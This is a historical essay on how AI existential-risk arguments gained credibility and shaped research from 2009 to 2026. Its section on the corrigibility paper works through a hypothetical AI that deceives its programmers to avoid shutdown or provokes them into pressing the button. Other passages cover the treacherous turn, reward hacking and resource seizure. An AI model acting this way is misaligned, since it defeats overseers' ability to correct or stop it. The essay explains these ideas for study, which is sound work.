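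The same month, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from 2023 to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 human researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, which might reflect greater ability. But the agreement among models adds little evidence, much like the agreement among the articles that repeated the 19%.

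### Whether to use the numbers at all

Bostrom defended subjective probabilities with the example of a cave that might contain a hungry lion. People have to decide whether to go in, and their decision implies some view of the odds even if they never write it down.

Ord, the superforecasters and the tournament's AI experts all considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction or a comparable disaster this century, though Ord's figure was 26 times the superforecasters'. Ord and the superforecasters also differed on how the risks compare with one another. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated it about five times as dangerous. These figures, from Hadshar's own table, don't support her suggestion that the two agreed on relative risk. Ranking AI first was still enough to affect priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000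 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, the superforecasters and the AI experts both gave AI the largest share.

Stating probabilities also makes disagreements clearer, since two people can both call a risk "serious" while disagreeing about how likely it is. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were much more worried. The participants spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for the source of their disagreement. It would have been difficult to choose the two groups without stated probabilities.

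Critics mainly complain that most of these figures aren't based on a model and have no track record to be judged by. Some of the best evidence for this comes from an Oxford paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). It found that predictions of when AI would arrive were scattered, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts, and concluded that models generally do better than unaided judgement. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

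In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that the tournament's participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that temperament accounts for some of the variation. This is a good reason to doubt anyone's exact figure, including the very low ones.

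The Singularity Institute instead argued from mechanism, describing how a catastrophe could happen. If someone claims that a machine will protect its goals, a critic can examine each step of the argument and try to build a machine that doesn't. A critic can't do this with a 5% estimate given without reasons. In the 2023 survey, 54% of AI researchers said that the problem of machines doing what people ask for rather than what they want was very important or among the most important in the field. Many of them gave extinction a low probability, so they could accept the mechanism without thinking a catastrophe was likely.

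We can't tell from a mechanism alone how often it will operate or whether people will prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues judged Omohundro's argument about AI drives much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each step of his argument, which is more useful than giving a mechanism or an overall probability alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a further objection, which *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* explains. A single p(doom) mixes up how dangerous AI is with how people will respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 95% if development continues and 5% if governments stop it. Someone who gives governments a 10% chance of acting arrives at:

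0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%

Someone who gives them a 70% chance arrives at 32%, although the two agree completely about AI. A third person might say 86% because they think nothing governments do would help. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that readers will take every high figure to mean that nothing would help, and stop trying. They would prefer separate estimates for different responses.

Agreeing on the probability of catastrophe would not settle what to do about it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* treats a 5% chance of killing everyone as far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole AI field. Bostrom calculated in 2026 that launching a superintelligence with a 95% chance of killing everyone would still be better than never launching one, if only people now alive are counted.

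## 2009 to 2026: how the two framings affected credibility

In 2008, participants at a meeting in Oxford rated AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, but few AI researchers took the idea seriously. By 2023, some of the most eminent AI researchers had signed a statement about the risk. One explanation is that Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues made the subject respectable. Other explanations are that AI improved, or that people listened once leading AI scientists spoke up.

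Decisions by editors, citing authors, funders, expert endorsers, and governments are evidence of credibility, but they don't all mean the same thing. Authors often cite work they disagree with, and a large grant may reflect one donor's opinion. An endorsement is stronger evidence when the endorser knows the field, had no earlier tie to the cause, and supports the specific claim. Someone could also come to respect the subject and still distrust the Singularity Institute.

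### AI researchers in 2009

Burden and colleagues call Martin Rees's early scepticism about the singularity "perfectly reasonable", since no formal framework or observations supported the claims in 2003. AI researchers had further reason for doubt because their own field seemed to be moving slowly.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They associated such ideas with futurists, novelists and film-makers, and named Ray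 Kurzweil but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky, although the Oxford volume had come out the year before.

The panellists suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. But they wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The interim report is good evidence of what senior researchers thought, but weaker evidence against the arguments, because Horvitz and Selman gave few reasons for the panel's doubts.

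Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the subject three and a half pages in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The five other risks they covered, such as unemployment, got a paragraph or two each. In their own example of a badly chosen goal, an AI told to minimise human suffering ends the human race, because people will always find some way to suffer. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), the textbook reached 1,200 universities.

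They cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their designs to be flawed and the machine to keep learning. They concluded that this required a system of checks and balances to keep a machine's goals friendly as it changed. That sounds more like the correctable goal system of 2001 than the 2008 chapter, which left out nearly all of the 2001 designs. They also credited the Riemann Hypothesis example to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

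MIRI welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure". The textbook citation was partly Oxford's doing, since the chapter had appeared in the Oxford volume.

### Philosophers take an interest

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought academics were neglecting an important question. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) observed that most discussion of the subject had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and listed Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute among the exceptions. However, an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute helped to run, prompted him to write the paper.

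Chalmers turned Good's argument into numbered premises, so critics could now say which one they rejected. The premises are that people will build AI of at least human level within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades, and that within further decades there will be AI that exceeds people as far as people exceed mice. Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

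Many people responded to Chalmers's article. Awret, introducing the first of two special journal issues on it, lists Daniel Dennett, Robin Hanson and Bostrom among the contributors, and Chalmers later replied to a symposium of 26 pieces. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter, also a contributor, called the article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

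Bostrom and Yudkowsky took a different approach to academic readers in their joint chapter for a Cambridge handbook, beginning with the example of a bank whose algorithm cannot see applicants' race but rejects black applicants anyway, perhaps because it uses their addresses. They wanted such systems to be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, with someone responsible when they fail. They discussed machines of general intelligence only after this.

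In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that a toaster's designer can foresee what will happen inside it. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could be confident that the moves would tend towards a win. The designer of a general AI would have to give a similar assurance about situations nobody had imagined, like an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is safe with no idea how it will fly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also asked when a machine would deserve moral consideration for its own sake. They ranked no threats and listed few failures, and catastrophe was one of several topics.

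### A centre at Cambridge

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, became interested in AI risk after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the University of Cambridge, Tallinn told him that on pessimistic days he considered an accident involving AI a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was impressed that someone from the software industry was so worried. Price, Tallinn and Rees then proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

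Tallinn admired the Singularity Institute before he co-founded the Cambridge centre. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he repeated a remark by Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Both groups therefore had some influence on the centre, which used Bostrom's term "existential risk" in its name.

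The founders of the Cambridge centre cared a good deal about how it was perceived. Price told the University of Cambridge that he wanted to give these issues "academic respectability", and that there was an added danger if people didn't investigate them for sociological reasons. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) used the phrases "believe it or not" and "Terminator style" to describe the plan. Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015) quotes Price as saying that they chose highly respected advisers to counter "any perception of flakiness". Stephen Hawking was one of these advisers. The centre also took on synthetic biology and climate change under Rees's influence.

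Price thought the plan had worked, and credited the centre with helping to make AI risk much more mainstream than it had been two years before. He was not a neutral judge, and those two years also saw the publication of *Superintelligence* and rapid progress in AI.

### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky is the most useful source on the change because he recorded his views before and after it. He co-founded GiveWell, whose readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. In his post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) advised against it.

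He wrote that if the institute built a superintelligence with a goal it believed was Friendly, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the proof. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought it much safer to build a "tool" than an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't drive you anywhere. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would act on goals of its own. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out irrelevant or meaningless.

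Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. Its supporters claimed unusual powers of reasoning but had few achievements to show for them. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. He thought that good arguments should have won it better endorsements. Peter Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but he had not seen either of them endorse its specific views. He still considered reducing existential risk a promising cause, so he doubted the institute more than the subject.

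Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who had read a draft, generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In its longer replies, the institute argued that a powerful tool would also need experts who could see where its advice might go wrong, and that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. Companies have since built agents on purpose, which supports the second point.

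Muehlhauser also described a division of labour in which the Future of Humanity Institute could give the subject Oxford's credibility through peer-reviewed papers and university-press books, while his own organisation was free to do research that seemed "weird" to the mainstream. He admitted that his organisation had acquired a somewhat bad reputation.

### Superintelligence and the 2015 letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, developed the case for worry and many of the failures that Yudkowsky had described. According to Burden and colleagues, Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and the publicity may have helped increase research and funding.

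Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he describes his surprise when that didn't happen. Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. None of the criticisms Karnofsky saw seemed compelling to him, and no AI researcher made Karnofsky's own argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

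He had assumed that experts must have good unpublished reasons for ignoring the institute. He concluded that most of them had never thought about the question, or had avoided it for fear of looking unserious. His change of mind is stronger evidence than a celebrity's praise, because it went against a prediction he had made and a position he had defended in public.

A conference organised by the Future of Life Institute in early 2015 strengthened Karnofsky's new view. Many AI researchers signed the open letter that followed. It called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which a person could support without expecting a catastrophe, and Karnofsky didn't read it as a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*. Musk gave $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, added to the programme.

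Karnofsky's conversion didn't extend to the whole existential-risk framing. In 2012 he had rejected Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should dominate any impersonal concern for humanity. In *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the three discussed which term to use, and Karnofsky preferred "global catastrophic risks".

### Money for an institute its funder doubted

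Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, eventually gave millions to the institute he had told people not to support, by then renamed MIRI. Before the first grant, it had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's recent papers. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The reviewers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The total output seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

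| Year | Grant to MIRI | Main reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Past contributions, and a chance that the reviewers had underrated the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review from one outstanding machine-learning researcher |
| 2019 | About $2.65 million over two years | Combined judgement of a committee |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million | Combined judgement of a committee |

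The 2017 reasons come from Open Philanthropy (2017), which was still sceptical of MIRI's research as a whole. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the last grant as about $6.2 million instead. With either figure, the grants total more than $13 million, enough to fund MIRI for over six years at its 2016 budget.

Open Philanthropy gave this money partly as credit for MIRI's early public explanations, so it doesn't show that the funder thought MIRI's research was good. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having explained the problem of giving AI the right values, publicly and at length, from as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky himself had called an example of what not to do, appeared that year.

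The funder also believed that MIRI had done harm by often communicating in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways. In the funder's view, this had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. This is the clearest evidence that MIRI's style held the subject back, though it comes from the funder's impressions rather than a survey of researchers.

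### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement's comparison of AI with other threats condensed Bostrom's 2002 method into a sentence. Signatories didn't have to accept a probability, a deadline or any account of how the disaster would happen, so it was easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign. The statement therefore shows little more than broad agreement that the risk deserves attention.

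Sceptics pointed out that company leaders may gain from describing their products as immensely powerful. That motive doesn't explain the academic signatories as easily. Hinton had just left Google so he could speak freely. He said he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm and listed problems of control among their concerns, but did not mention extinction.

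### Critics of the field

As existential risk became an academic subject, people inside universities began to criticise its assumptions. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's dominant approach combined transhumanism, a form of utilitarianism that counts possible future people, and a belief that the far future matters most. Few people hold all these views, but Bostrom's definition built them in by counting a failure to reach posthumanity as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from the question of which future is best, and many more people to have a say.

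Cremer and Kemp also reported losing friends and collaborators over whether to publish, partly because some feared that funders would turn against them and their institutions. If their account is right, a field that depended on a few donors may have looked more united than it was.

The criticism of the definition is fair, and Bostrom's grid also didn't clearly separate a bad future from one he merely thought too small. But the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on his ethics, because an AI that killed everyone would be a disaster on almost any moral view. Toby Ord had already offered several other reasons in *The Precipice*, including duties to past generations and the interests of people alive today.

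In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of general AI to a group of connected movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and linked those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and Torres used to write within the existential-risk field. They argued that people who promise utopia or warn of extinction draw attention and money away from harms that AI companies already cause, such as discrimination and exploited labour.

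The history is partly right, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came from transhumanist circles. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected to the label in 2023, saying that it lumped together people with conflicting politics. More basically, an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is sound. Hinton and Bengio also don't fit the story well, because they spent decades working on neural networks and became worried late.

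Gebru and Torres's best argument is that engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made much the same point using the example of a toaster. Gebru and Torres wanted developers to build narrow systems, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a new kind of engineering that could verify what a general system is trying to do.

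### The end of the Oxford institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, less than a year after the extinction statement. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, admitted in its final report that the institute had not put enough effort into university politics or its relations with the faculty.

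The closure of Bostrom's institute weakened the claim that Oxford gave the subject a secure academic home. It is poor evidence that scholars had rejected the subject, since the dispute, as the institute described it, was administrative, and other centres carried on. The field's standing also seems to have no longer depended on the institute, because governments had by then set up their own AI safety institutes and kept them running after the closure.

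### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a mainstream publisher, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. David Shariatmadari recommended it in the *Guardian*, but Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, found its digressions exasperating, and Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* rejected its central argument. In the *Atlantic*, Adam Becker argued that such warnings help AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do.

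Some former officials were more receptive. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called the book's account compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that current development would lead to extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, recommended the book as essential reading.

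In 2012, Karnofsky complained that the institute could find almost nobody impressive to vouch for it. By 2025 it could find such people, and it had not softened its message. Their support came as recommendations on a book's cover, which are weak endorsements because publishers ask for them and print only the good ones.

### Official language in 2026

Governments have mostly adopted the wider idea of catastrophe. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they deal with "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. *Global Catastrophic Risks* had used a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths, 200,000 times as many.

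The failure catalogue also influenced the same law, which lists an AI evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of loss of control, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In February 2026 the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired with the support of some 30 governments, treated loss of control as a serious subject on which experts disagree.

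Officials don't need to believe in existential risk to write such rules. A threshold of 50 deaths is useful to regulators because incidents of that size may occur, and courts can establish whether one did. The wording of the 2026 rules shows that loss of control has become a normal concern of government, but it doesn't show that governments share Bostrom's estimate of the stakes.

### Oxford, AI progress or the scientists

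Karnofsky's experience is the best evidence that Oxford gave the argument credibility. He thought Bostrom and the institute were making nearly the same argument, but people received it very differently. Bostrom had a university post, a respected publisher and a calmer style, and Karnofsky also thought Bostrom's book was clearer. Karnofsky's experience doesn't show which of these mattered. Much of what Bostrom made respectable was the institute's failure catalogue. Bostrom's own ranked list of threats had been available since 2002 but had little effect on AI researchers.

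This comparison is hard to interpret because deep learning took off in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky says that learning about deep learning made him think agents would be easier to build than tools, and that their workings would be hard to inspect. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, Selman recalled that the early warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He attributed the change of mood among researchers mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear, and did not list Bostrom's book among the reasons.

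Progress in AI can't explain all of the gain in credibility, because some of it came before that progress. The textbook, Chalmers's article and the plan for the Cambridge centre all date from before the effects of deep learning were widely known. Philosophers and a few authors could take the subject seriously while AI progress still seemed slow. But the Singularity Institute contributed to all three, through Yudkowsky's chapter, the Summit and Tallinn, so they don't show that the subject could become respectable only through Oxford.

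Progress in AI did not improve everyone's reputation equally. Deep learning was famous by 2016, yet Open Philanthropy still thought that MIRI's manner put researchers off. Evidently, it still mattered who made the argument and how they made it.

By 2023 the scientists' warnings probably mattered more to governments than anything written at Oxford. Those warnings were partly a response to progress in AI, since Hinton and Bengio said that recent language models had changed their minds. But progress alone doesn't show which dangers to expect. In talks that year Hinton warned that an AI able to set its own subgoals would seek more control. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had made this argument about convergent subgoals before 2010.

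The ideas often gained credibility as people stopped naming their authors. Russell and Norvig credited Minsky with the Riemann Hypothesis example. When Selman recommended "Friendly AI by design" to his colleagues, he put Russell's name beside it instead of Yudkowsky's.

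## 2009 to 2026: what the two framings led researchers to study

Because people often repeated these ideas without naming their authors, citations and shared authors are the best evidence of how each framing influenced research. On the Singularity Institute's side, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described a field that hardly existed yet. They wrote that the institute was too small to do all the research itself, and proposed four programmes for others to join:

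- designing AI that can rewrite itself and keep the same goals
- working out how to copy the brains of people with known motives into computers
- modelling how AI might develop and go wrong, with tools from economics and game theory
- improving forecasts and international cooperation, partly to avoid an AI arms race

The research on self-rewriting AI continued the failure catalogue. The institute's 2010 summary also cites Bostrom's work on brain copying and risk models, and its reading list includes his 2002 paper for other possible causes of human extinction. So the institute was already borrowing from the existential-risk framing by then.

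### From catalogue entries to open problems

By then the institute hoped to guarantee what an AI would try to do, though not whether it would succeed. The guarantee had to survive perhaps a million changes to the AI's code, which ordinary reliability can't achieve. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

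This explains the institute's interest in mathematical proof, which dominates the technical agenda it published as MIRI in December 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make it cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the danger and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for much of the argument. They left out problems that other researchers were already working on, and chose ones that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. For example, if an AI has a reason to deceive its programmers, they can't safely rely on it to work out how to prevent that deception.

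The agenda turned wireheading into a question about how to score an AI. A well-known formal measure of intelligence rates a program by the reward it collects, and that reward depends on what the program observes. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the programs that scored highest would probably be ones that seized control of their own observations. Scoring the state of the world instead would avoid this, but then the AI has to work out what the goal refers to in its own model of the world. An AI told to make diamonds, defined by the arrangement of their atoms, might come to model the world with quantum physics, where nothing is labelled "atom". They called this the ontology identification problem.

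They also studied an obstacle to the proof that Yudkowsky had wanted. Before an AI replaces itself with a more intelligent version, it might try to prove that the new version reasons soundly. If both use the same formal logic, the AI would have to prove that its own logic is sound, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency. Hibbard had raised Gödel's result as an objection in 2005. MIRI had partial solutions for simplified cases by 2014, but Yudkowsky's 2004 remark that keeping a goal stable was relatively straightforward in theory now looked too optimistic.

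Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could fully write out what people intend, even for simple tasks, so an AI would have to learn people's intentions. This put them closer to Hibbard than Yudkowsky had been in 2006, but they kept his objection about smiley faces. An AI that learned from examples of happy people might fill the world with simple mechanical figures that imitated happiness. They wanted the AI to notice questions its examples left open, such as whether the figures had to be human, and to ask about them.

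### A button that an AI would leave alone

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied how to make an AI accept correction. They called an AI corrigible if it lets people change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds only successors that behave the same way. Three of the four authors, including Yudkowsky, worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

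They began with an AI that has a shutdown button. It gets value from its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. At a cost of 1 to its work, the AI could deceive them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. If the reward for shutting down is c, the three choices are worth:

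- Behave honestly: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c
- Deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c
- Provoke the programmers: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c

| Reward for shutting down (c) | Honest | Deceive | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the reward for shutdown is low, the AI hides its faults to avoid being shut down, and if it is high, the AI misbehaves on purpose to bring shutdown about. Honesty is the AI's best option only when the reward, c, is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that whenever such manipulative actions exist, some rewards are too low to prevent deception and others are high enough to encourage deliberate misbehavior. Setting the reward equal to the value of the work makes the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button, and Armstrong developed a general method for this. But an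 indifferent AI has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. None of the paper's proposals met all its requirements.

The paper also rejects two remedies similar to ones Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. He had wanted an AI to treat its goals as guesses that programmers could correct. Soares and colleagues argued that such an AI would still resist changes to the rule by which it interprets the evidence. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, for instance, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist attempts to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Yudkowsky had also proposed firm rules against concealment. The 2015 paper compares penalties for deception to fitting a refrigerator inside a toaster that burns the bread. The AI would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty missed.

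MIRI started a different, more engineering-based research programme in 2017, but by the end of 2020 its leaders thought it had largely failed. In a later newsletter, MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority, while continuing to support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and somewhat more hopeful about an agreement between governments. Researchers elsewhere still study corrigibility, and philosophers and computer scientists still publish on the shutdown problem.

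### Comparing risks and choosing when to take them

The existential-risk framing led mostly to research on comparing threats and on AI governance, neither of which involves designing a machine. The 2008 survey, Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament all continued Bostrom's comparison of threats. The governance research grew out of his interest in what governments should do. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn looked for ways in which superintelligence would differ from ordinary policy problems, and worked out which considerations therefore deserve extra weight. Allan Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute.

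Researchers used economic models to study differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. Bostrom lists several in his 2026 paper on timing. His own 2003 contribution showed that very long delays could be worthwhile in theory if they reduced existential risk and future generations counted. Also in 2003, he recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model favours faster economic growth, because a richer world spends more on safety and gets through its most dangerous period sooner.

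In a 2021 model by Binder, waiting to launch superintelligence makes it safer but exposes people to other dangers, so they should wait as long as the proportional gain in safety from more time exceeds the risk from those dangers. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. If another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, waiting is worthwhile. If it would raise the chance only from 95% to 95.1%, a gain of about 0.1%, it is time to launch. The best time to launch therefore depends on how quickly research makes superintelligence safer, which nobody knows how to measure.

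### Where the two lines met

*Superintelligence* combined the two approaches. Bostrom argued that AI was an existential risk and then described how a superintelligence might fail, in far more detail than he had in 2002. John Danaher goes through Bostrom's three "malignant" failures in a commentary published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology.

Perverse instantiation occurs when an AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers would hate. If they tell it to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Yudkowsky had already described faces wired into smiles in *Magical Categories*. Bostrom added the sequence of attempted fixes, each of which the AI can get around.

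In infrastructure profusion, an AI takes over enormous resources to serve a modest goal. Bostrom's examples were his own paperclips, the Riemann Hypothesis and wireheading. An AI whose goal is to maximise its future reward signal could seize the signal and set it to the maximum. It would then have a use for everything within reach to keep the signal there, so a wireheaded AI needn't be harmless. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's 2001 reply to the story of the AI with a counter, because in Bostrom's example the signal really is the goal.

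A superintelligence might commit "mind crime" by simulating conscious minds in great detail, for instance to predict people, and then torturing or deleting them. This idea comes more from the question of when a machine deserves moral consideration, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised in their joint chapter, than from either man's list of catastrophes.

Danaher was unsure what to make of the argument, because Bostrom answers each proposed safeguard with another possibility, and it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before we can ignore it. The most difficult case is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. The institute's 2010 summary had already warned that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful. The corrigibility paper in turn borrows Bostrom's names for both the treacherous turn and perverse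 instantiation.

Turchin and Denkenberger combined the lists in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They treated Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and *Superintelligence* as the standard account and sorted several dozen catastrophes in a grid. One axis is the AI's power, from today's limited programs to an AI that has spread across the galaxy. The other is whose action causes the disaster, so readers can see whom to watch. The paperclip maximiser appears under AI that doesn't share human values, and the smile maximiser under AI that misinterprets them. Terrorists with swarms of armed drones appear under human malice, at a much lower level of AI power.

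One column of Turchin and Denkenberger's classification covers disasters caused by having no AI, such as a danger that a superintelligence could have prevented. This column comes from Bostrom's framing, since a catalogue of AI failures would not normally include the absence of AI. But Turchin and Denkenberger did not rank the risks as Bostrom did in 2002, because they left the relative probability of each risk to future work.

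### Did machine learning discover the problems for itself?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016 and did more than either tradition to bring safety into machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (side effects), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift). The fifth problem was how to supervise the robot when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort.

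"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that researchers could study accidents without discussing superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion less precise. Two of the problems it covered, exploration and distributional shift, already had their own technical literature. This evidence suggests that the paper grew out of machine learning.

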